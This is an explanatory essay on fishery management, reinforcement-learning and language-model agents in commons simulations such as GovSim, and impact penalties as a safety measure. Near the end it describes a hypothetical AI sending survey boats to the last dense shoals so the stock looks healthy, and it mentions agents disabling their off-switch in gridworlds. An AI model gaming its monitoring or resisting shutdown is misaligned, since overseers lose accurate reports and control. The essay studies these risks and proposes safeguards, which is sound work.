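The agent protected a predator it earned nothing for because the designers had included the species in the simulator, let the agent see its exact numbers, and written a fine for losing it. They had to list the harm in advance, which impact penalties are meant to make unnecessary. The fine also shrinks over time, from 10 for a near-extinction in year 10 to 0.67 for one in year 150. By then the main deterrent is the catch the agent loses when the simulation stops, and that also shrinks as year 200 approaches.

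### Why agents finish off a doomed stock

In the one-species fishery, the agent learned to stop fishing when the stock was below a certain size, but at some very small stock sizes it fished hard again. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think it learned this early in training, when stocks were often about to crash. If a stock is going to die out anyway, catching the last fish earns more than leaving them. Once the agent had improved, it rarely encountered such small stocks, so it had little chance to unlearn this behavior.

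Boettiger and colleagues calculated their harvest plans instead of having an agent learn them, and found the same behavior in the best possible plan, so it wasn't only an accident of training. When a model predicts that a population can't persist below a threshold, the plan that maximizes the catch is to take every remaining fish as soon as the stock falls below it.

That is correct for the reward, but it could be disastrous in a real lake, because the model may be wrong about which stocks are doomed. For example, if a walleye simulator left out the rare bursts of young that helped Alberta's lakes recover, an agent trained in it might catch the adults that would have produced the next burst.

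### Similar catches from very different fishing

In the walleye simulations described earlier, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared learned and conventional harvest rules by running each of five policies through 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. One policy was Canada's default precautionary rule, which bans fishing when the stock is below 40 percent of a reference biomass and raises the harvest rate steadily until the stock reaches 80 percent. The table gives average scores for each of the three rewards, and scores in different columns aren't comparable.

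| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| A rule of the same shape, optimized | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network that sees biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network that sees biomass and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the neural networks did no better than an optimized three-parameter rule. They did better only for trophy fish, where the network that also received mean weight as an input scored 32 percent higher than the best simple policy. After a year with many young fish, this network stopped fishing until those fish were about 10 to 15 years old, then harvested them in a burst at a rate of about 75 percent.

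The highest-yielding policies harvest fish in very different ways. The optimized rule takes 63 percent of the fish in rich years and none in the poorest, while the fixed rate takes 13 percent every year and still brings in 94 percent of the optimized rule's total catch. If many policies earn nearly the same reward, even a small penalty for side effects could steer the agent to the one that does the least harm elsewhere. Without a penalty, the agent will accept any amount of disruption for the last few percent of the catch.

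The designer would still have to work out which policy does the least harm. A fixed rate avoids sudden bursts of fishing, but it keeps taking fish from a depleted lake. The designer can't use the simulator to decide because it models only walleye.

### When the simulator is wrong

The main experiments in all three reinforcement learning studies test each agent in the same simulator that trained it. *Pretty Darn Good Control* comes closest to testing an agent outside its training conditions. It randomly changes the three-species model's settings, typically by up to 20 percent, and trains a new agent after each change. These agents still outperform constant escapement, which shows that the method works in many different fisheries, but not that an agent can cope with a fishery its designers misunderstood.

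The algorithms in these studies are "model-free", which means that they never use the growth equations directly. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues see this as an advantage when nobody knows the exact equations. Being model-free doesn't protect the agent from a bad simulator, though, because the simulator's equations generate everything the agent experiences. The researchers recognize this problem and suggest training one agent on a range of simulators, which they think real fisheries will probably require. That would take much more computing power than they used for each of their agents, which took half an hour to an hour.

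The clearest evidence about wrong models comes from the plans calculated by Boettiger and colleagues, where planning with a model that had no threshold destroyed the stock. In their main example, planning with a model of the correct form, with its numbers estimated from the same limited data, led instead to too little fishing. This left the stock near its natural size, which reduced the catch but did no lasting harm.

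A reinforcement learning agent would probably have done no better if it had been trained on the wrong model. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' quota agent came very close to the calculated best policy for its simulator. In a simulator without a threshold, an equally good learner would come close to the plan that wiped out the fish.

### Language models at a shared lake

A language model can set a catch limit without any training in a fishery simulator. The best-known test of this is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100:

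next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

The agents can take half the fish every month, or 10 tonnes each when the lake is full, without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the lake collapses permanently. A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same mathematics, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, and ran each model 15 times in all. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month or two. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since.

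The models failed partly because they didn't work out what their catches would do to the lake. In a separate test, where a model chose a catch without a group discussion, even the best models picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Discussion helped them agree on a limit, and agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 percent.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This increased average survival by four months. They describe the sentence as a prompt for moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But it also gives the agents a limit they would otherwise have to calculate, so the experiment can't show whether the moral prompt or the number made the difference.

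A replication suggests that the arithmetic matters. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishing version three times for each of 12 models. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for 12 months in every run, but it collapsed within about two months under the other nine models. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tonnes each. With the extra sentence, the same model took exactly the sustainable amount all year.

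Curvo and colleagues also reversed the task, so that agents had to give something up to remove trash from a shared house. Nearly all the models succeeded, including most of those that had emptied the lake. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The results may have a simpler explanation, because a model that tends to name large numbers would empty the lake but also clean the house.

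Groups with different models did well only when the more capable model had a large majority. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much in the first month, then accepted the limit the others proposed, and the lake lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it lasted the year in one run out of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month. But four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the lake going for less than four months on average.

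Overfishing is much easier to reverse in GovSim's lake than in a real fishery. If the agents reduce the lake to 10 tonnes and then stop fishing, it is full again in four months, whereas northern cod needed decades. The agents' instructions also include the rate at which the fish multiply. If the fish multiplied by 1.8 a month instead of 2, agents who kept taking 50 tonnes a month would start the first four months with 100, 90, 72 and 40 tonnes, and would empty the lake in the fourth. A model that succeeds in GovSim can apply a growth rule it has been given, but a fishery manager usually has to find out what the rule is.

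### What happens over longer periods

Twelve decisions are also very few. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks that go on for much longer. The tasks included harvesting a renewable resource sustainably, keeping one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, and balancing several goals that each have diminishing returns.

The models often acted sensibly for many steps and then drifted. Some stopped keeping to their targets, or pursued one goal without limit and neglected the rest. Others began repeating their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures consistently looked like those of a system maximizing a single number, so the models weren't just losing track of the conversation.

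These runaway failures occurred mainly in tasks with targets or competing goals, so they are weaker evidence about harvesting a single resource. But real fisheries have competing goals, and a manager who has to keep hake, sea lions and fishing jobs within acceptable limits has a problem closer to the tasks in which the models drifted. In that case, a good first year would not reliably predict how the same model would manage the fishery later.

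### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of drift by having each language model make its decisions in advance. The model described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a short program, which played the whole game. People can read the program before using it, but it can only respond to situations that its code covers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning short to save money.

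In the game about a shared resource, each of n agents takes either a small share of the stock, 1/(2n), or a large one, 1/n. If S′ is what remains and k is the most the resource can hold, the next stock is

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k)

up to a maximum of k. When everyone takes the small share, half the stock remains and grows back completely. When everyone takes the large share, nothing remains.

The equation shows how much restraint the agents need to sustain the resource. If three-quarters of them take the small share in every round, the stock settles at 44 percent of its maximum, and the total catch is 44 percent lower than it would be if they all did. If only two-thirds take the small share, the stock dwindles to nothing. Yet in every round, an agent that takes the large share gets twice as much as one that takes the small share.

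The researchers asked for two kinds of strategy, one that puts the group first and one that puts the agent's own user first. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. In groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the total catch was 91 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, only 19 percent did, and the total catch was 15 percent of the way to the best result.

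Willis and colleagues explain that a small group sometimes consists entirely of group-minded strategies, which then earn so much that other users copy them, but that this hardly ever happens in a group of 64. Even when every strategy in a group of 64 came from Gemini and was meant to put the group first, the catch reached only about half of what was possible.

The agents in this game couldn't talk or identify one another, and discussion had clearly helped in GovSim, so the results apply best to large fleets with little contact between boats. In such a fleet, giving each boat its own well-behaved AI could still lead to overfishing, because owners would have a reason to switch to a more aggressive one.

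### Rules the agents write themselves

Fishing communities often deal with this problem by making rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents in a GovSim lake do the same. The agents propose laws as short programs and vote on them after software tests each one and shows its likely effects. A law that passes applies automatically in every later round. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that.

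Rehm ran eight language models five times each on three lakes. The table shows how often the group got through all 12 rounds without any agent dropping out for lack of fish.

| Most fish the lake can hold | Sustainable catch at the end (35 needed) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5 percent | 75 percent |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0 percent | 2.5 percent |

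Laws seemed to help in the lake with plenty of fish, but the gain isn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also had almost no effect on overfishing there, as the study's overshoot score was 20.8 without laws and 19.8 with them.

The poorest lake can support four agents but not five. The agents often proposed laws that would remove one of them, but only 1.6 percent of these laws passed when the software's preview named the agent to be removed. Catch limits passed 35 percent of the time. In a controlled test of one removal law, 8 percent of votes were in favor when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, compared with 55 percent when the same removal would happen only in a later crisis.

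Two changes helped in the poorest lake. Letting the models reason longer raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, and every success involved removing at least one agent. Starting with 100 units in a shared treasury also raised it to 27.5 percent, but all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successes. The comparable choice in a real fishery is between forcing some boats out and supporting their owners financially while the catch is low.

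Rehm scores a run by what happens to the agents. Fish left in the lake don't add to the score, so a group could succeed even if the lake was nearly empty after the last round.

### What an impact penalty would do in these tests

None of the agents in these studies had an impact penalty. The closest was the fine for near-extinction in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, which covers only three named species. SafeLife tests impact penalties, but its patterns of cells don't model any real population.

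GovSim's equation lets us calculate the effect of a penalty. Suppose one agent manages the whole lake and is penalized for each tonne by which a month's fishing reduces the next month's stock, compared with not fishing that month.

| Fish in the lake | Next month without fishing | Largest catch with no penalty | Next month after that catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
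| 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Each further tonne of catch lowers next month's stock by 2 tonnes, so any scale factor above 0.5 makes catching it unprofitable. The agent would always leave at least 50 tonnes in the lake, which is the constant escapement policy that gives the largest lasting catch. No scale factor would be too high, because the sustainable catch from a full lake carries no penalty.

A penalty would thus look excellent in GovSim, but only because the lake refills completely every month. In Schaefer's logistic model, any sustained catch keeps the stock below its unfished size. The example stock from the section on maximum sustainable yield is 500,000 tonnes below that size when the fleet takes the sustainable maximum. An agent with an inaction baseline fixed at the start would be penalized for that difference every year, and a high enough scale factor would stop it from fishing.

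A fairer test would use something like the three-species fishery, with a predator the reward leaves out, a threshold the agent isn't given, and surveys with realistic errors. Researchers could train agents with and without a penalty, then test both in a second simulator with a different threshold. If the penalized agent kept the predator alive there without giving up most of the catch, that would be much better evidence than success in a lake where the fish double every month.

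## What does caution require in practice?

Fishery managers rarely know where a stock's threshold lies. Many therefore agree on rules while the stock is still healthy, so that nobody has to negotiate a response during a decline. A UN treaty made this a duty for fish that cross national boundaries (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, 1995).

The treaty requires two reference points for each stock, a limit and a target. The limit marks the edge of the range scientists consider biologically safe, and managers aim for the target. The risk of crossing the limit must be "very low". Managers may overshoot the target in some years, but not on average. If the data are poor, managers set provisional points by comparison with a better-known stock and monitor the fishery more closely.

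The treaty treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a limit, while the older convention on Atlantic tuna implies that the same rate is the target. According to FAO, the tuna commission's scientists noted this possible conflict. A fleet that aims for a rate will exceed it about half the time if its errors are random, so the MSY rate protects the stock much less as a target than as a limit.

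Pew's *Reference Points & Rules* recommends a wider gap between target and limit for vulnerable stocks and uncertain data. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, builds uncertainty into a precautionary level:

precautionary level = limit × e^(1.645σ)

Here σ is the typical error of the stock estimate on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate is at the precautionary level, the true stock has about a 5 percent chance of being below the limit. The precautionary level is 1.39 times the limit when σ is 0.2 and 1.93 times when σ is 0.4. Canada's 1987 estimate of northern cod was about two-thirds too high, which is more than the 39 percent margin at σ = 0.2 covers.

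### Cutting the catch as the stock falls

A harvest control rule turns the reference points into a catch. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues write the usual form as

- U = 0 if B is below X₁
- U = Y × (B − X₁)/(X₂ − X₁) if B is between X₁ and X₂
- U = Y if B is above X₂

where B is the estimated stock, U is the share the fleet may catch, and Y is the highest share allowed.

The earlier example stock has a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes and an MSY of 100,000 tonnes a year. Suppose managers set X₁ at 200,000 tonnes, X₂ at 400,000 and Y at 20 percent. If the stock falls to 300,000 tonnes, the rule halves the rate to 10 percent and the fleet lands 30,000 tonnes. Natural growth adds 84,000 tonnes that year, so the stock gains 54,000 after the catch. A fixed quota of 100,000 tonnes would shrink it by 16,000.

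The slope also limits the damage from a bad estimate. If managers overestimate the stock by two-thirds, as in the earlier example, the sloped rule leaves 231,000 tonnes in the sea, compared with 167,000 under the constant rate. If they think the stock is twice its true size, the constant rate wipes it out, while the sloped rule leaves 182,000 tonnes. Even with the sloped rule, the managers would be overfishing in both cases without knowing it.

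A badly chosen slope reduces the catch. In the walleye simulations, Canada's default rule closed the fishery below 0.73 kilograms of fish per hectare, while the optimized rule allowed fishing down to 0.42. The default rule yielded about 10 percent less. That difference is slightly smaller than the typical variation between simulated runs, so people fishing a single lake might never notice it.

### What does a safety margin cost?

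Some fisheries still use fixed quotas, which they can make safer by catching less than the MSY. In the logistic model, with a quota of 75 percent of MSY, or 75,000 tonnes, the example stock settles at 750,000 tonnes. It collapses only if something pushes it below 250,000 tonnes, compared with 500,000 at the full MSY.

| Quota (tonnes a year) | Stock settles at | Collapses if it falls below | Sudden loss it can survive |
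|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | None |
| 90,000 | 658,000 | 342,000 | 48 percent |
| 75,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 | 67 percent |
| 50,000 | 854,000 | 146,000 | 83 percent |

Cutting the quota by the first 10,000 tonnes gives the most protection. Going from 75,000 to 50,000 tonnes gives up two and a half times as much catch as that first cut and adds only 16 percentage points. The margin also protects against small errors in the MSY estimate, but a quota of 75,000 tonnes still destroys the stock if the true MSY is 70,000.

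Caution sacrifices less catch when it lowers the fishing rate than when it lowers the quota. Cutting the rate from 20 to 15 percent reduces the long-run catch by only 6 percent, because the stock grows to 625,000 tonnes. Gulland and Boerema (1973), in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, noted that the last 1 percent of the catch takes a disproportionate amount of extra fishing. In the logistic model, it takes 11 percent more fishing. But a fixed rate depends on an accurate estimate of the stock each year.

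Managers can also close part of the sea to fishing. In 1998 Timothy Lauck, Colin Clark and colleagues proposed marine reserves as a way to put precaution into practice. Suppose 30 percent of the example stock's habitat is closed and adult fish stay where they are. The reserve then holds up to 300,000 tonnes even if managers misjudge everything outside it, and young fish that drift out can help rebuild the rest. The open area yields at most 70,000 tonnes a year, 30,000 less than the whole habitat could. If the fish move freely, boats can catch them outside the reserve, and closing the area without lowering the total quota protects almost nothing.

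### Testing a rule before anyone uses it

Management strategy evaluation tests a harvest rule in simulated fisheries before anyone applies it to a real one. The ISC, a scientific committee for North Pacific tuna, did this for Pacific bluefin. Its analysts built several operating models, each describing a different way the real stock might behave. They used a model to generate survey and catch data that included errors, then ran a simulated stock assessment on those data. The harvest rule set a quota based on the assessment, simulated fleets caught the fish, and the cycle repeated. After 23 simulated years, the analysts scored each rule against the managers' objectives.

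A small version with the example stock shows why using several models matters. Each simulation starts with 500,000 tonnes of fish and has no random shocks. The table gives the long-run yearly catch under each rule, in tonnes.

| Rule | Everything as assumed | Survey two-thirds too high | Growth 30 percent slower | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Stock dies out | Stock dies out |
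| Quota of 75,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | Stock dies out | Stock dies out |
| Constant rate of 20 percent | 100,000 | 56,000 | 57,000 | Stock dies out |
| Sloped rule | 100,000 | 71,000 | 66,000 | 45,000 |

In the first column, three of the rules look equally good and the smaller quota looks wasteful. Only the sloped rule keeps the stock alive in every column. With random shocks, the quota of 100,000 would fail in all of them.

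Managers have to state their objectives as numbers before such a test can rank anything. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) lists its objectives for tropical tunas in *multiTT MSE*. Each stock must have less than a 15 percent chance of falling below its limit, and the quota may change by no more than 25 percent from one period to the next. Both numbers are judgments about how much risk and disruption people should accept. The cap on quota changes helps fishing companies plan, but it slows the response to a crisis. If a stock suddenly halves, managers need three periods of maximum cuts to reduce the quota by at least half.

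*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) lists the method's main difficulties, which include stating objectives, describing uncertainty and ranking the plausibility of models. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues add that the method can only choose among rules someone thought to test. A learning agent could widen that choice.

The operating models also have to include whatever the rule might damage. UC Davis' *A Fixed-Effort Fishery More Sustainable for Economy and Environment* describes a study of thousands of single-species fisheries in hundreds of simulated food webs. Fishing an abundant species was less likely to wipe out that species but more likely to drive others extinct, so such a fishery would pass a test that modeled only the fished species.

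Even a well-tested rule needs conditions for suspending it. For northern albacore, ICCAT's *NALB MSE* (2025) lists evidence that the stock is in a state considered implausible during testing, that the necessary data are missing or no longer suitable, or that the catch exceeds the quota. Scientists check these conditions every year. For bluefin tuna, ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* reports that scientists couldn't agree in 2025 whether exceptional circumstances had arisen.

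### When governments override the advice

For 2026, ICES advised catching either no North Sea cod or at most 12,280 tonnes. Governments set quotas of 14,035 tonnes, and the expected catch, including fish thrown back, is 21,131 tonnes, according to Norway's marine research institute (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år*, 2026). Two of the three cod populations there are below their limits, and boats can't easily avoid them because they mix with the third for most of the year. The advice for 2027 is to catch either none or at most 8,574 tonnes. In October 2026, 29 scientists urged the British government to follow scientific advice on catch limits (Cahill, *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters*, 2026).

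*Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models* notes that managers who received a range of estimates often chose quotas from the risky end. A harvest rule agreed in advance gives managers less room to do this. It can also outlast a political break. Russia left ICES in December 2025, but Norwegian and Russian scientists still apply the agreed harvest rules in their joint advice on Arctic stocks (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*).

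Fishing rules can also allow larger catches. European ministers raised the Baltic sprat quota for 2027 by 44 percent, in line with the advice, while keeping cod fishing tightly restricted (*EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

### Acting before scientists agree

The general argument for such rules is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement requires more caution when information is poor. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, so nobody may fish until they have shown it is safe.

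*Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) argues for acting early because scientific consensus may never come. Nobody can run controlled, repeated experiments on a whole ocean, and natural variation hides overfishing until it is severe. Before California's sardine population collapsed, the state's scientists recommended a quota, but the industry found other scientists who said that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible.

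Ludwig and colleagues describe a financial ratchet that makes waiting worse. Companies buy more boats in good years and ask for subsidies to keep those boats working in bad years, so the fleet grows but rarely shrinks. Knowledge alone doesn't stop this kind of damage either. Irrigation had ruined wheat land in ancient Sumer by making the soil salty, and people ignored an 1899 warning that it would do the same in California.

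Ludwig and colleagues recommend hedging and choosing actions that are reversible and informative. These aims can conflict, since the same article argues that nobody can find the sustainable catch without first exceeding it. Its claim that people inevitably overexploit resources was too strong, given that Hilborn, a coauthor of the article, reported growing fish stocks in a 2020 review.

The safe minimum standard accounts for costs more clearly. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952, and Richard Bishop later gave it its now common form, which requires keeping enough of a species or habitat for it to survive unless the social cost is unacceptably high. For the example stock, this could mean a ban on fishing below 200,000 tonnes. The ban would cost nothing in most years because it would apply only after a severe decline.

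Critics object that inaction carries risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Closing a fishery takes away food and wages, and shoppers may switch to fish from a worse-managed sea. The 25,000 tonnes given up under the 75 percent quota would supply 480,000 people with a kilogram of whole fish a week. ICES (2025) acknowledged that its advice to stop catching cod, haddock, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea would have serious consequences for coastal communities. A Scottish fishing leader called the zero-catch advice for cod "a mad proposal" (*ICES issues zero-catch cod advice* (2025)). Caution can also be unnecessary. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues cite evidence that many Alberta lakes had surplus walleye under plans meant to aim for MSY.

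The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that the principle makes sense in a narrower set of cases, where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition doesn't hold for a crew that can't pay its bills during a closure. Compensation could change that, so paying crews to stay in port is part of the case for closing a fishery.

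Defenders can also point out that many of the fish spared by a needlessly low quota will still be there next year, while a stock near a threshold may need decades to recover from a quota that is too high. This is a good argument for a temporary cut, but a weak one for keeping a healthy fishery closed year after year.

### When does a possible collapse call for more caution?

More danger doesn't always justify leaving more fish in the sea. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, worked out the best policy for a manager who wants the largest discounted income. Without any risk of a shift, the manager should keep the stock s at the size where

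G′(s) = δ

Here G(s) is the stock's yearly growth, G′(s) is the extra growth from leaving one more tonne in the water, and δ is the discount rate. A fish is worth leaving in the water as long as it adds to the stock faster than the money from selling it would earn interest.

Suppose there is a yearly chance h that the whole stock disappears, whatever the fleet does. The condition becomes G′(s) = δ + h, so the manager keeps a smaller stock, catching more fish now because those left in the sea may vanish. If the shift instead makes the stock less productive without killing any fish, a risk the fleet can't affect doesn't change the catch before the shift, because the manager can adjust afterward.

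Caution pays when a larger stock makes the shift less likely. For a shift that reduces growth, the condition is

G′(s) = δ + [h′(s)/(δ + h(s))] × [G(s) − δV(s)/p]

where V(s) is the value of the fishery after the shift and p is the price of fish. The last bracket is the yearly income that the shift would take away, measured in fish, and it is positive. Because h falls as the stock grows, h′(s) is negative. The right side is therefore below δ, and the best stock is larger than it would be without the risk.

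The table applies these formulas to the example stock with a discount rate of 5 percent. Without risk, the best stock is 437,500 tonnes.

| Effect of the shift | Risk of 2 percent a year, whatever the stock | Risk falls from 4 percent for an empty sea to zero for an unfished one |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | 412,500 | 482,000 |
| Halves the carrying capacity | 437,500 | 464,000 |

The 482,000-tonne figure depends on how strongly fishing affects the risk. If the risk falls only from 2.25 to 1.75 percent across the same range, the best stock is 421,000 tonnes, which is lower than the best stock with no risk. The two motives conflict, and Polasky and colleagues describe the result for this case as ambiguous. They also cite work by Brozovic and Schlenker in which the best level of caution first rises with uncertainty, then falls when uncertainty is very large, because caution can then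 do little to prevent the shift.

These results assume that the manager knows how the risk depends on the stock, can sell any amount at a constant price, and cares only about income. A manager who also cared about the sea lions that eat the fish would have a reason to leave more in every case. The model also leaves out learning. But the formulas describe what an AI would do if it maximized discounted catch. Such an AI would fish harder if it wrongly concluded that a collapse was unavoidable. A penalty with an inaction baseline would then restrain it less, because the AI would predict that the stock collapses in the baseline too.

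### Requirements for an AI

The first requirement is a hard limit on extraction, enforced by a separate program that the agent can't change. An impact penalty can't supply this limit, because the agent will accept the penalty whenever the extra reward is larger. Suppose the largest possible penalty equals 300,000 tonnes of catch. In the last year that counts toward its reward, the agent could land 100,000 tonnes sustainably or empty the example stock for 500,000. It would empty the stock, because that leaves the equivalent of 200,000 tonnes after the penalty. The limit should follow a sloped rule that lowers the allowed catch as the stock shrinks, since a fixed tonnage would become dangerous. Below the limit, a penalty can help the agent choose the least disruptive of several policies with similar catches.

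Designers should also test the agent across rival models and keep some of those models out of its training. Otherwise, the agent can learn the quirks of the simulators used to test it. A penalty can't replace this testing because it also depends on a simulator. Designers could calculate the deviation in several models and penalize the agent for the largest. This would make the penalty more useful but also push the agent further toward inaction.

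Someone other than the AI has to do the monitoring. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement lists ways to check what fleets report, including vessel tracking, observers on board and sampling in port, and it requires data on discarded fish and non-target species. An AI that chose where survey boats went could send them to the last dense shoals, making the stock look healthy. Penalizing the AI for measured change doesn't help here and may do harm, because the AI would then benefit from measurements that miss the change.

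An agent needs stopping rules before it starts work. The albacore conditions are a good model, but for cases like bluefin in 2025, the rules should also cover what happens if the experts can't agree. They also need to include a safe fallback. For a fishery, this could be a low quota that people have already approved, and for a dam, it would be control by trained operators. Impact penalties don't determine when to stop, but a penalty on gains in the agent's own power may still help, since it kept agents from disabling their off-switch in the gridworlds.

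New systems should start in a limited area. Under the treaty, new fisheries begin with cautious catch limits and expand only once there are enough data to judge their effects. An AI could begin with three of Alberta's 30 or so walleye lakes. The trial would have to last well over five years, because a loss of young fish takes that long to show up in the catch. A penalty on total change slightly favors a small trial, but it doesn't affect whether the trial is long enough or the lakes are typical. It also discourages the large changes in catch from which managers would learn the most.

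Impact penalties are most useful for deciding which actions need human approval. A reachability measure can flag an action that the simulator finds no way to reverse, and the agent would then have to wait for a person instead of taking a penalty and going ahead. The measure will miss thresholds that aren't in the simulator, so some actions, such as introducing a species or draining a wetland, should always need approval. Small changes need a running total, because 60 increases that each look harmless can bring a stock to the edge of collapse. Approval could expire once the total change since the last review passes a set amount.

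Human approval is weak protection if the people who give it are under pressure to raise the catch, as the North Sea cod quotas show. An agency could make it easier to lower the catch than to raise it. The AI or any responsible official could lower the catch at once, subject to a review within a year so that needless cuts don't become permanent. Raising it above the level the tested rule allows would require a published decision that includes each rival model's predictions and the name of whoever approved the increase.
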